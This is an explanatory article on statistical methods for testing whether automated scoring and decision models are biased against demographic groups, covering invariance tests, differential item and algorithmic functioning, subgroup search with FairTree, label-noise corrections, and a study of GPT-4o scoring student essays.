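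If the model scores second-language speakers too low on two of the six questions, perhaps because those questions call for a long story, the intercepts of those two outputs will differ between the groups. But a penalty of 3 points on all six would look like a true difference of 3 points, just as a modesty bias in every questionnaire item would. This risk is greater for a model than for a questionnaire because the same algorithm scores every answer, so a large weight on answer length affects all six outputs.

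The factor may not be the construct either. Outputs computed from the same transcript and features tend to correlate, whatever they are supposed to measure. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues scored personality traits from chatbot interviews with 130 students and 88 working adults. Scores for different traits were not distinct enough, and the researchers concluded that the effects of the method outweighed the variance specific to each trait. With data like these, an invariant factor might be a general tendency to write long and agreeable answers. *How well can an AI chatbot infer personality?*, with 1,444 students, reports a factor structure comparable to that of self-reports, but again relatively poor separation between traits. That comparison is between machine scores and questionnaire scores, so it does not show whether the structure is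 the same for women and men or for first- and second-language speakers.

Tests of invariance between groups of real people on such outputs are scarce, but recent studies have used the same statistics for related questions. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tests invariance between men and women simulated by a language model. Constraining the loadings to be equal lowered CFI only from 0.954 to 0.953. Constraining the intercepts as well lowered it to 0.932, a drop about twice the customary limit of 0.01, and χ² rose by 273 for 19 degrees of freedom. The researchers acknowledged limited evidence for scalar invariance but still counted their hypothesis as supported. Since no real person answered the items, the result concerns how the language model portrays men and women.

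*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares people's answers to a 44-item personality questionnaire with answers from "digital twins", language models that simulate those individuals. Several items had different loadings in the two sets of answers. The groups compared are humans and models, so the test checks whether simulated answers can replace real ones. Testing for group bias would require running the comparison within each demographic group and checking whether the twins differ more from the humans in some groups than in others.

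### The predicted score beside questionnaire items

Instead of adding the questionnaire items up to a label, the analyst can keep them separate and put the predicted score next to them in one factor model. For the predicted score,

Ŷ = τ + λξ + γG + δ

where ξ is the trait behind the questionnaire items, G is 1 in the focal group, and δ is the residual. The model also lets the mean of ξ differ between groups. The coefficient γ is a direct path from group to score, meaning the part of the gap that the trait doesn't explain. Psychometricians call this a MIMIC model, for multiple indicators and multiple causes.

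This design improves on matching on the label because its factor model separates the trait from the random error in each item. The model also allows groups to have different trait distributions. Tay and colleagues recommended matched samples largely because machine learning had no procedure that estimated such distributions along with the bias, as factor analysis and IRT do. This design borrows that procedure, but it requires item-level answers from perhaps several hundred people in each group.

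The questionnaire items now serve as the anchors, so their fairness matters. In the earlier example, modest answers made the focal group look 0.625 standard deviations less extraverted than it was. If the predicted score is fair and has a loading of 6, γ will be 6 × 0.625 = +3.75. A fair model would therefore appear to favour second-language speakers, while a model that reproduced the questionnaire's bias would show no direct effect. The basic version also assumes the same loading in both groups, so it detects only uniform bias. Adding an interaction between group and trait can test for non-uniform bias.

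Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias*, ran an early trial of a similar design with an IRT model. They took one speaking question for grades 2 and 3 from an English proficiency test for pupils in seven US states, transcribed the answers with Google's speech recognition, and trained BERT, a language model, to predict the human score of 0, 1 or 2. Its predictions matched the human score on 89% of held-out answers, but 77% of all answers had earned a 2, so a program that always predicted 2 would have come fairly close.

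The DIF analysis covered 9,505 answers, including the four-fifths used for training. Among pupils of the same overall proficiency, it compared girls with boys and six home-language groups with Spanish speakers. For each pair, a Wald test (a relative of Lord's chi-square) checked whether the automated score had the same discrimination and the same difficulties in both groups. None of the 14 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing, and the human scores showed no significant DIF either.

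That result is less reassuring than it seems. Vietnamese speakers differed from Spanish speakers in difficulty with a p-value of 0.0025, just above the strictest threshold of 0.0018. The published thresholds correspond to a false discovery rate of 2.5%, and at the more common 5%, the strictest threshold would have been about 0.0036 and the difference would have been significant. Four of the six focal language groups had fewer than 430 pupils, so the tests could have missed moderate differences. Kwako and colleagues also excluded 642 blank transcripts, some from children who had whispered, so the tests could not show whether blank transcripts were more common in some groups. They drew no general conclusion from a single short question.

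In a larger follow-up study, *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* (2023), Kwako, Wan and colleagues used 15,000 pupils, ten native-language groups and six speaking questions, three for grades 2–3 and three for grades 9–12. They matched pupils on their listening, reading and writing results, which BERT had not scored, so the matching variable came from outside the model. They measured effect size as the difference between matched pupils in standard deviations of the speaking score, and counted DIF as moderate from 0.17 and strong from 0.25.

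In grades 9–12, human scores already showed moderate DIF by native language, averaging 0.196 across the groups. BERT's scores showed 0.025 more (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.039), a statistically significant but very small increase. Longer questions had more DIF than shorter ones under both human and machine scoring.

Most groups in grades 9–12 did better on the speaking questions than Spanish speakers with the same results in the other skills. Pupils who read equally well may still speak English at different levels, so the 0.196 could partly reflect a true difference in speaking rather than bias. The comparison between human and machine scores is more reliable because a flaw in the matching affects both about equally. It supports the narrower conclusion that BERT added little to any difference already in the human scores.

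### Features as items

The remaining design tests the model's inputs. The analyst checks whether each feature has the same average in both groups among people with equal labels. Zhang, Dorans and colleagues (2017) named the method in *Differential Feature Functioning in Automated Essay Scoring* and applied it to an essay-scoring program. Its strength is that it can locate a problem. For example, if answer length differs by 80 words between groups at equal labels and the use of "we" doesn't differ, the team knows to examine answer length.

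A flagged feature may still have no effect on the score, because its weight is close to zero or because another feature compensates for it. For a linear model, the weighted-sum formula shows whether this is the case. For more complex models, Tay and colleagues suggest removing the feature, retraining, and checking whether the gap at equal labels shrinks. Features are also imperfect substitutes for questionnaire items, because test developers write items to reflect the trait, whereas an algorithm may use anything that correlates with the label. A feature that differs between groups has therefore not necessarily failed as a measure of extraversion.

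Loukina and colleagues screened the 77 features of their speech-scoring model in this way. Among speakers with equal human scores, native language explained from less than 0.1% to 11% of the variance in each feature, with a median of 3.4%. They discarded every feature above 3% and retrained the model on the remaining 34.

| | All 77 features | 34 screened features |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human scores | 0.71 | 0.67 |
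| Variance in error explained by native language, at equal human scores | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| Variance in error explained by native language, without matching | 1.7% | 4.5% |

The screening halved the group difference among people with equal human scores and reduced accuracy only slightly, but it increased the group difference when people were not matched on those scores. Part of this increase probably arose because a less accurate model shrinks group averages further towards the middle, as in the artificial example.

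The screening matches people on the label, so errors in the label affect it too. As an alternative, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) describes identifying troublesome features with errors-in-variables regression, which allows for random error in a predictor such as the human score. The method requires an estimate of the size of that error, and it doesn't correct a label that is systematically too low for one group.

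This design requires a list of meaningful features. D'Mello et al. (2022), in *Psychological Measurement in the Information Age*, note that deep neural networks can learn their own internal representations directly from raw data. An analyst could test thousands of those internal values for group differences, but if a flagged value had no known meaning, the team wouldn't know what to fix. For such a model, the designs that use its scores are more informative.

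## How are DIF tests run on a model's decisions and errors?

A company that scores applicants' extraversion turns each score into a decision, such as inviting everyone above a cut-off to a second interview. An analyst can treat this yes-or-no decision as the studied item in a DIF analysis. The analyst can also test the model's errors (the differences between predicted scores and labels) to find groups in which they are unusually large or tend to have the same sign.

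### Differential algorithmic functioning

Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, adapted DIF analysis to decisions under the name differential algorithmic functioning (DAF). The analysis needs three variables. D is 1 if the algorithm takes some action, such as inviting an applicant, and 0 if it doesn't. G is the person's group. W is the fair attribute, which is one or more characteristics that the analyst considers a legitimate basis for the decision. The algorithm is free of DAF if

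P(D = 1 | W, G) = P(D = 1 | W)

for every group and every level of W. This is the invariance equation with the decision in place of the score and W in place of θ. Even an algorithm with a fixed rule can have a probability between 0 and 1 here, because people with the same W differ in the other inputs.

The equation doesn't contain the label, so a DAF analysis, unlike matching on labels, can detect a bias that the model has copied from them, provided that W is free of the same bias. (If the analyst puts the true outcome in place of W, the same tests check separation.)

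The condition itself is older than the name. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes it as conditional statistical parity, with the example of defendants who have the same number of prior convictions: courts should detain equal proportions of them in each race group. Suk and Han added the distinction between uniform and non-uniform differences, and tests for both. They compare the odds of the action at each level of W:

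Δ(W) = odds(D = 1 | W, focal group) / odds(D = 1 | W, reference group)

Suppose the company uses the extraversion questionnaire as W. Among applicants who score 50, it invites 20% of the focal group and 33% of the reference group, so the odds of an invitation are 0.25 and 0.5. Among those who score 70, it invites 50% and 67%, so the odds are 1 and 2. Δ is 0.5 at both scores, so the DAF is uniform. If the company invited equal shares of the two groups at a score of 70 but not at 50, the DAF would be non-uniform.

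### The three adapted tests

The Mantel-Haenszel test and logistic regression can be applied to a model's decisions almost unchanged. For the Mantel-Haenszel test, the analyst sorts people into bands of W and counts decisions instead of answers. The logistic regression predicts the decision from W, the group and their interaction.

The residual-based test needs a bigger change. Its original version takes each person's expected answer from an IRT model, and a single decision has no such model. Suk and Han replace it with an ensemble of machine-learning models:

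1. Fit a model that predicts D from W alone, without the group. Suk and Han use SuperLearner, which fits generalised linear models, random forests and neural networks and combines their predictions according to how well they do on held-out data.
2. Calculate each person's residual, r = D − D̂, where D̂ is the predicted probability of the action.
3. Subtract the reference group's average residual from the focal group's. This difference, RDAF_R, is sensitive to uniform DAF.
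4. Do the same with the squared residuals. This difference, RDAF_S, is sensitive to non-uniform DAF.
5. Combine the two into RDAF_RS = QᵀΣ⁻¹Q, where Q lists both differences minus their expected values and Σ is their covariance matrix. Without DAF, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the 5% threshold is 5.99.

An example shows why step 4 is necessary. Suppose the two groups are the same size and half of each has a low W. Among people with a low W, the company invites 30% of the focal group and 10% of the reference group. Among people with a high W, it invites 70% of the focal group and 90% of the reference group. The ensemble, which isn't given group membership, predicts 20% for everyone with a low W and 80% for everyone with a high W. The focal group's average residual is +0.10 at the low level and −0.10 at the high level, and the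 reference group's residuals are the reverse, so both groups average zero and RDAF_R is zero. But the average squared residual is 0.22 in the focal group and 0.10 in the reference group, so RDAF_S is 0.12.

The ensemble can fit a relationship of almost any shape between W and the decision. Logistic regression fits a straight line, so it can produce false alarms if the true relationship is curved. Neither method helps much where the groups barely overlap on W. If nearly everyone with a low W belongs to the focal group, the ensemble's prediction there is the focal group's own rate, and the residuals average close to zero whatever the algorithm does.

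Suk and Han tried the tests on simulated decisions for 1,000 people in each group. When the groups' odds differed by a factor of 1.49 at every level of W, all three methods detected the difference in at least 95% of data sets. When the advantage switched from one group to the other along the scale, the Mantel-Haenszel test detected the difference in only 5% of data sets, which is no better than chance, and a simple comparison of the groups' overall rates also missed it. The interaction term in the logistic model detected it in 88% and the squared residuals in 86%.

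### Which children should repeat kindergarten?

Suk and Han demonstrated the method on an algorithm that could help teachers decide which children should repeat kindergarten. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 11,532 pupils from a nationally representative US study of children who were in kindergarten in 1998–99. The model used 60 variables to predict whether a school had held a child back. These included gender, race, Hispanic ethnicity and poverty, so the model could use group membership directly.

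For the fair attribute, Suk and Han used factor analysis to combine six kindergarten test scores (reading, mathematics and general knowledge, each in autumn and spring) into one ability score. They argued that the decision should depend on general ability rather than performance in one subject. The Mantel-Haenszel test used 20 bands of this score. Few pupils in the sample had been held back, so the researchers ran every test at a series of low cut-offs, from a predicted probability of 0.25 to 0.50 in steps of 0.05.

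Overall retention rates differed significantly between groups for all four protected variables at every cut-off. After matching on ability, the results depended on the cut-off. Up to 0.40, all three methods detected DAF by gender, race and ethnicity, and the logistic and residual-based tests indicated that it was non-uniform. At a cut-off of 0.25, gender showed the clearest crossing pattern. For poverty, the residual-based test detected non-uniform DAF at cut-offs below 0.40, but logistic regression detected no DAF at any cut-off. Suk and Han suspect that the two tests differ in their power to detect non-uniform DAF.

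At cut-offs above 0.40 the flags disappeared, and the researchers concluded that a higher cut-off can rid the algorithm of DAF. The fitted curves partly support this. At 0.45 the two groups' curves roughly coincide, though they separate somewhat by race and poverty among the weakest pupils.

A loss of statistical power could produce the same pattern. A cut-off so high that the algorithm holds nobody back satisfies the DAF condition, and a slightly lower one leaves the tests very few positive decisions to compare. Suppose each group has 5,000 pupils with the same distribution of ability. If the algorithm holds back 150 pupils in one group and 100 in the other, the odds ratio is about 1.5 and its logarithm is more than three standard errors from zero. If a higher cut-off reduces those numbers to 15 and 10, the odds ratio is still about 1.5, but its logarithm is only one standard error from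 zero. The 95% confidence interval now runs from 0.67 to 3.3, so the test detects no difference even though the algorithm treats the groups as unequally as before.

Suk and Han don't report how many children the algorithm held back at each cut-off. Their later analysis of the same survey, *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning* (2024), gives the average estimated probability of retention as 0.039, so children above 0.45 must be a small minority. The difference in overall rates was still significant at 0.50, so the algorithm held back enough children for a large gap to be detected. The gap among equally able children would normally be smaller and so harder to detect. It is therefore unclear whether the higher cut-offs removed the DAF or only made it harder to detect. A p-value above 0.05 can't distinguish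 between these, but an odds ratio with its confidence interval and the number of positive decisions in each group would help.

A high cut-off may also defeat the algorithm's purpose, because it misses most of the children whom schools hold back. Suk and Han warn against an algorithm that is fair but ineffective.

### How a biased fair attribute hides bias

The matching variable in a DIF analysis of a test represents what the test is supposed to measure, but in a DAF analysis someone has to choose what the decision should depend on. *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* (2020) treats this as an advantage because decision-makers or inspectors can pick any variables they consider fair. However, their choice can determine the result in advance. If they choose no fair attribute, the condition requires equal selection rates in every group. If the fair attribute W is the model's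 own predicted probability, the condition always holds, because two people with the same probability always get the same decision.

A plausible attribute can also mislead if it is biased. Suppose a school holds back every kindergartner who scores below 30 on a test in English, and children who speak another language at home score four points below their true ability. With the test score as W, there is no DAF, since children with equal scores are treated alike. Yet children with a true ability of at least 30 but below 34 move up to first grade if they speak English at home and repeat kindergarten if they don't.

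Now suppose that a better algorithm judges true ability correctly, perhaps from teachers' observations, and holds back exactly the children whose true ability is below 30. Among children who score between 26 and 30 on the test, it holds back everyone from English-speaking homes and nobody from the other group. With this W, the DAF tests will make the fair algorithm appear to discriminate against English speakers, although they don't flag the biased one.

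The retention study depends on the same assumption. Its result for Hispanic children is evidence about bias only if the six test scores measure their ability as well as they measure other children's. Suk and Han acknowledge in the later paper that a badly chosen or measured attribute can lead to wrong conclusions, and that the effect of measurement bias on DAF analysis still needs systematic research. One precaution is to run invariance and DIF tests on the fair attribute before the DAF analysis, as Tay and colleagues advise for labels.

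An accurately measured attribute can still be a poor choice for matching. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) points out that if the conditioning variables are good proxies for the protected group, any conditional criterion can permit discrimination against that group. For instance, a lender who matches applicants on neighbourhood may find no racial difference in a city where the neighbourhoods are segregated. Suk and Han suggest that where subject knowledge is limited, researchers may choose fair attributes by statistical importance, such as the contribution to R² or to classification accuracy. This requires care, because a variable can predict decisions well because it carries the bias. When several attributes are defensible, it is safer to report the results for each.

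### Combinations of groups

An algorithm can look acceptable for girls and for older pupils but still disadvantage older girls. Suk and Han found an example in a model that recommended pupils in Colombia for conditional cash transfers, payments tied to schooling. The fair attribute was SISBEN, the country's official poverty index.

| Pupils | Number | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Boys, not older than usual for their grade | 1,443 | 74.7% |
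| Boys, older than usual | 437 | 75.3% |
| Girls, not older than usual | 1,603 | 73.9% |
| Girls, older than usual | 389 | 59.4% |

Overall, 71% of girls and 75% of boys got a recommendation, a gap of four points, but the gap for older girls was about 15 points. The four groups had similar chances among the poorest pupils. As the poverty index rose, the older girls' chances fell quickly, while the other groups' chances stayed fairly level.

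Suk and Han call this interactive DAF, meaning that the effect of one protected variable depends on another among people with the same W. Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale used to measure the effects. Suppose the chance of a favourable decision is 80% for the most favoured group, and that being female and being older each halve the odds. The chance is then 67% with either characteristic alone and 50% with both. There is no interaction in odds ratios, but there is one in percentage points, because two separate losses of 13.3 points would leave 53.3%.

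Three methods adapted from DIF testing check for differential algorithmic functioning (DAF) across several subgroups. A generalised Mantel-Haenszel test compares all the subgroups at once but can't identify the type of DAF. Logistic regression with interaction terms can identify the type. The third method adds a penalty that shrinks whole sets of group coefficients to zero, and it reports DAF if any coefficients remain nonzero. In simulations with 500 people in each of four subgroups, logistic regression detected a moderate interaction in 80% of data sets and the penalised methods in 44% to 48%. With 1,000 people in each subgroup, the detection rates rose to 98% for logistic regression and 78% to 83% for the penalised methods.

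Small subgroups are therefore a serious problem. When Suk and Han returned to the retention data, their sample included 3,627 white boys and 3,391 white girls, but only 670 Black boys and 663 Black girls. At an average probability of 0.039, schools would be expected to hold back about 26 of the Black girls. All three methods found DAF among the four subgroups at every cut-off from 0.20 to 0.30. Logistic regression found no interaction at any cut-off, but the penalised method found one at some, and Suk and Han call the evidence conflicting.

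The number of tests also grows quickly. With three racial groups and two income levels, an analyst can make 19 pairwise comparisons: three by race, one by income and 15 between the six combinations. If 19 independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests.

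An and Kim (2025) show in *Beg to DIFfer* that the Bonferroni correction is too strict when groups overlap. The same people are compared by race, by income and by combinations of the two, so false alarms tend to occur together, and the correction allows for more of them than there are. In simulations with 1,000 examinees and a 20-item test without DIF, the false-alarm rate under Bonferroni fell below the intended 5%, and it fell further as race and income overlapped more. This strictness also makes the test less likely to find real DIF.

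Overlap can also create false findings. When An and Kim built DIF by income into one item, comparisons by race flagged the item too often if most high-income examinees were of one race, a problem they call signal interference. Their solution to both problems is a parametric bootstrap. The analyst simulates many sets of answers from a fitted model without DIF, keeping each person's real group memberships. The analyst then runs all the tests on every simulated set and records the smallest p-value from each. An observed p-value counts as significant only if it is lower than 95% of these minimums. For signal interference, the analyst builds the income effect into the simulated answers and looks for DIF beyond what that effect produces.

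The correction brought the false-alarm rates back to about 5%, but the analyst has to identify the real source of DIF first. If race and income both cause DIF and overlap heavily, the estimate for whichever comes first includes part of the other's effect, and the method tends to miss the second. The same reasoning should apply to decisions if a model of D given W replaces the item model.

### Letting the data find the subgroup

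Testing every combination still requires a list of groups, and a variable such as age has no natural dividing line. *Rasch Trees* (Strobl, Kopf and Zeileis, 2013) proposed a method that finds the groups from the data. The method fits one Rasch model to everybody, then tests whether the item difficulties are stable across each background variable, such as age, gender or education. If they aren't, it splits the sample on the variable with the strongest instability, at the point where two separate models fit best. It repeats the procedure in each part until it finds no more instability or the parts become too small. The resulting groups might be women, men up to 34 and men over 34.

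A Rasch tree describes its groups by known characteristics, unlike statistical methods that search for hidden classes of respondents. But it tests all the items together, so it doesn't directly identify which items have DIF. *Item focussed Trees for the Identification of Items in Differential Item Functioning* (2015) instead grows a separate tree for each item, and *Detection of Uniform and Non-Uniform Differential Item Functioning by Item Focussed Trees* (2015) extends this approach to non-uniform DIF.

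Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, applies the same approach to the errors of a predictive model. The quantity under test is R = predicted score − label. To test for bias along age, the algorithm sorts people from youngest to oldest and adds up their errors, after subtracting the overall average error R̄:

W_bias(t) = [1 / (σ√n)] × Σ (Rᵢ − R̄), summed over the youngest share t of the sample

Here n is the sample size and σ the standard deviation of the errors. (This W is not the fair attribute.) If the errors are unrelated to age, the sum fluctuates around zero. If the model scores everyone under 25 too low, the sum falls steadily until 25 and then rises back toward zero. The test statistic is the sum's largest distance from zero, with a threshold of 1.358 at the 5% level. The turning point shows where to split the sample.

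The algorithm then repeats the calculation with squared errors to find groups whose scores are more erratic. If it has already found a shift in the average, it first subtracts each side's mean so that the shift isn't mistaken for extra variance. For unordered categories such as native language, it uses half of the data to rank the categories by average error and the other half for the test. It corrects for the number of variables, splits the data on the variable with the smallest p-value and repeats the process in each part. Debelak also built a slower version that shuffles people between groups 5,000 times and compares the real difference in average loss with the differences after shuffling.

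Debelak simulated essay scores from 1 to 4 and five yes-or-no characteristics, one of which could affect the errors. The table shows the share of data sets in which each method flagged something. SliceLine is an existing machine-learning tool that searches for subgroups with large errors.

| People | True gap in average error | FairTree, cumulative sums | FairTree, shuffling | SliceLine, sensitive setting |
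|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 2% | 4% | 94% |
| 500 | none | 3% | 4% | 26% |
| 1,000 | none | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 11% | 6% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.2 | 94% | 9% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 100% | 17% | 14% |

SliceLine flagged nothing in any condition at its default setting. The shuffling version and SliceLine probably do badly because they use squared errors. A shift of 0.2 points raises an average squared error only from 0.25 to 0.29. The cumulative sum, in contrast, keeps the sign of each error.

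The cumulative sum is less sensitive to small groups. If a share p of the sample has an average error that differs by δ from everyone else's, the sum peaks at roughly √n × p(1 − p) × δ/σ. With 500 people and a difference of half a standard deviation, the peak is 2.8 for two equal halves but 1.0 for a group of 10%, which is below the threshold. Debelak's results follow this pattern. For a gap of 0.25 points in a sample of 500, FairTree detected 99.9% of cases when the groups were equal, 91% when the smaller group had 100 people and 32% when it had 50. For a gap of 0.5 points, it detected 94% even when the smaller group was 10% of the sample.

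FairTree also correctly identified the type of problem in 89% of data sets with only a bias, 83% with only a difference in variance and 80% with both. Knowing the type can help in choosing a repair. Debelak suggests that erratic scores often call for more or better data on the group, while a bias may call for a change in training.

FairTree can confuse related causes, as can the DIF tests that An and Kim studied. When one essay topic carried a penalty and boys chose topics differently from girls, FairTree flagged something in every data set but correctly identified the topic in only 66% of them.

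Debelak then trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and altered its predictions for a test set of about 9,000 people by adding a constant error of 0.35 for everyone under 25 and random noise for everyone who worked more than 55 hours a week. Both versions of FairTree detected both faults and did not flag a scrambled control variable. However, the cumulative-sum version labelled each fault as a mixture of bias and variance, probably because small existing differences are statistically significant in a sample of this size. When Debelak grouped ages into decades, FairTree put the break at 35 instead of 25. FairTree does not yet remove splits that are too small to matter, so an analyst should estimate the size of each gap. New data are preferable for this because the algorithm chose the groups for their large differences.

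A more basic limitation is that FairTree compares average errors without matching people on the label. Suppose a model's average prediction for people with label Y is 20 + 0.6Y, whatever their group. The average error is then −2 in a group with an average label of 55 and +2 in a group with an average label of 45. FairTree would report a bias of four points, for the same reason that Loukina and colleagues' artificial predictor seemed to disadvantage German speakers. The simulations couldn't reveal this problem because every group had the same distribution of labels and the predictions were centred on them. An analyst could avoid it in this example by regressing the predictions on the labels and giving FairTree the residuals.

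## Can noise in the labels look like bias in the model?

Random error in a test score makes DIF matching less accurate, and random error in a label does the same when an analyst matches people on the label. If the groups differ in the trait, the DIF analysis can then show bias in an unbiased model.

### Why equal labels can go with unequal traits

Suppose that extraversion averages 50 among first-language speakers and 45 among second-language speakers, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The questionnaire score is Y = θ + E, and its reliability within each group, written ρ (rho), is 0.8. The straight line that best estimates the trait from the label has the slope Cov(θ, Y)/Var(Y) = Var(θ)/Var(Y) = ρ, and it passes through the group's mean μ_g. So

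E[θ | Y, G = g] = ρY + (1 − ρ)μ_g

Among people with a label of 60, the average trait level is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58 in the reference group and 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 45 = 57 in the focal group. These averages are exact if trait and error are normally distributed, and otherwise they are the best linear approximations.

Now take an interview model whose predicted score equals θ plus an error that is unrelated to group membership and to the error in the label. This model is invariant. Yet among people with equal labels, its average scores differ by

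false gap = (1 − ρ)(μ₁ − μ₂)

which is 0.2 × 5 = 1 point, or 0.1 standard deviations of the trait. Sočan's formula for people with equal test scores contains the same term. If predictions rise by only λ points for each point of the trait, the false gap is λ times as large.

A high label tends to overstate a person's true level because of random error. More people have a true level of 57 than of 63, so among those who score 60, more had an error that raised their score than one that lowered it. Levels this high are rarer still in the focal group, so the average upward error among its members who score 60 is larger. The model works from a different source, the interview, so on average it doesn't reproduce these errors.

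A larger sample makes the problem worse. If predictions scatter around the trait with a standard deviation of 6 points, the one-point gap is about 1.3 standard errors with 200 people per group and 6.7 with 5,000. With the larger sample, the analyst gets a highly significant result even though nothing is wrong with the model.

The artefact always makes the group with the lower mean look disadvantaged, so it can also hide real bias. With γ for the model's true bias, the gap at equal labels is

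γ + λ(1 − ρ)(μ_F − μ_R)

Suppose second-language speakers average 55 instead of 45 and the model scores them one point too low. The artefact is now +1, which cancels the bias of −1, so the test shows no difference.

Label noise can also look like bias when the labels are less reliable for one group, even if both groups have the same mean. Second-language speakers, the focal group, may misread more of the questionnaire. Suppose its reliability is 0.6 for them and 0.8 for the reference group, and both groups average 50. At a label of 70, the expected trait levels are 62 in the focal group and 66 in the reference group, and at a label of 30 they are 38 and 34. An invariant model will therefore appear to underrate the focal group's extraverts and overrate its introverts.

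### Correcting for error in the label

DIF researchers found this problem in test scores long before anyone matched on labels. *Modification of the Mantel-Haenszel and Logistic Regression DIF Procedures* (2009) notes that both methods produce too many false positives when the groups' means are far apart, the test is short and the sample is large. Short tests tend to be less reliable, so all three conditions are consistent with the formula.

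SIBTEST's regression correction deals with it by estimating the true level behind each matching score. Applied to labels, the estimate for group g is

T̂_g(Y) = μ_g + ρ_g(Y − μ_g)

The analyst then moves each group's average prediction at that label to the midpoint T̄(Y) of the two estimates:

adjusted average = observed average + m_g × [T̄(Y) − T̂_g(Y)]

where m_g is how much the average prediction rises for each one-point rise in the estimated true level. In the example, the estimates at a label of 60 are 58 and 57 and m is 1. The reference group's average falls from 58 to 57.5, the focal group's rises from 57 to 57.5, and the false gap disappears. The 2009 study added this correction to the Mantel-Haenszel test and logistic regression. Shih, Liu and Wang (2014), in *Controlling Type I Error Rates in Assessing DIF for Logistic Regression Method*, combined it with a search for unbiased anchor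 items. The original correction is a straight line, and later versions of SIBTEST allow a curve.

Errors-in-variables regression corrects the slope instead. With two groups, an ordinary regression of the predicted score on the label and the group estimates the group effect as

(difference in average predictions) − b × (difference in average labels)

where b is the slope within groups. Random error in the label flattens this slope by the factor ρ, so the correction is to replace b with b/ρ. The focal group's average is 5 points lower on both the predictions and the labels, and b is 0.8. The ordinary estimate is −5 + 0.8 × 5 = −1, which is the false gap, and the corrected estimate is −5 + 1 × 5 = 0.

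The result depends on getting the reliability, ρ, right. If the analyst assumes a reliability of 0.9, the estimate is −0.56, so more than half of the false gap remains. At 0.7 it is +0.71, and the model seems to favour the focal group. The analyst also has to choose the right kind of reliability, one that counts every error the label doesn't share with the model's input. A writer's luck with an essay topic affects the essay itself, which is what both the human raters and a scoring model assess, so agreement between raters is the relevant figure. Answers to an extraversion questionnaire also depend on the volunteer's mood that day. Agreement between the questionnaire's items doesn't reveal that error, but repeating the questionnaire some weeks later does.

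Repeated ratings reduce the noise in the labels and make it possible to estimate how much there is. If one rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability kρ/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]. The human raters in Loukina and colleagues' speaking test correlated at 0.66, which implies a false gap of 0.17 standard deviations between groups whose true means are half a standard deviation apart. Averaging two ratings would lower the gap to 0.10, and averaging four would lower it to 0.06. Rating everything four times is expensive, but a second rating of a small random subset is enough to estimate the error variance, which is half the variance of the difference between the two ratings.

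### Methods for automated scoring

Johnson and McCaffrey (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring*, apply these ideas to machine scores for written answers. They define a response's true score T as the average score it would get from all possible raters, and call the machine score M fair if it is independent of group given T. This is separation with T as the outcome. They object to regressions on the observed human score, such as the one Loukina and colleagues ran, because rater error can make a fair score look unfair.

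They propose two tests. One is errors-in-variables regression, which they extend to several groups by subtracting the estimated error variance before solving for the coefficients. The other resembles the factor model that puts the predicted score beside questionnaire items, but here the human ratings H serve as the anchors:

H = T + ε

M = γ_g + λ_g T + ζ

The analyst tests whether the intercept γ, the loading λ and the variance of the residual ζ are the same in every group. This test of strict invariance for the machine score has 3(K − 1) degrees of freedom for K groups.

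A third method comes from Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022), in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*. It combines the human and the machine score into one statistic that holds all the information they give about T. With normal errors, such a statistic is

S = H + (λσ²_ε / σ²_ζ) M

where the two variances are those of the rater error and the machine's residual. If the machine score is fair, its distribution among responses with the same S no longer depends on T, so the groups should not differ there even if their true means do.

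Johnson and McCaffrey tried their two tests on three reading questions for middle school students, each with 16,000 to 18,500 answers. A second person had rated about 5% of the answers. The scoring model was deliberately simple, a weighted sum of indicators for pairs of letters. The last column gives the gap in machine scores, in standard deviations, between Asian students and American Indian or Alaska Native students with equal true scores.

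| Question | Correlation of two raters | Correlation of rater and machine | Factor model, χ² (18 df) | Errors in variables, χ² (6 df) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 84.5 | 17.5 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 139.8 | 9.9 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 396.4 | 212.5 | 0.32 |

The 5% thresholds are 28.9 and 12.6, so every test is significant except the errors-in-variables test of question 2. That test checks only for shifts in the average, while the factor model also checks loadings and residual variances, which may be why the two disagree. The gaps on the first two questions are small.

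The gap on the third question remains after the correction for rater error. The researchers traced much of it to the model's features. Asian students more often repeated words from the question, such as "persuasive", and the letter pairs in those words raised the model's scores. They also used more distinct letter pairs (127 on average, compared with 82), which alone accounted for about 0.07 points on a four-point scale.

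All three methods correct only for random error and assume that the human ratings are otherwise unbiased.

### GPT-4o and 13,121 school essays

In 2024, Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had OpenAI's GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. They gave it the human raters' scoring guide, which used a scale from 1 to 6, but no graded examples and no information about the writers. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, published the main results from their June draft.

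The human scores averaged 3.7 and GPT-4o's averaged 2.8. GPT-4o's average was about 0.9 points below the human average for white, Black and Hispanic students, and 1.1 points below it for Asian American students (3.2 against 4.3). Johnson and Zhang adjusted these differences for the randomness of human ratings. They judged the extra penalty for Asian Americans not terribly large, but too large to ignore, and could not explain it.

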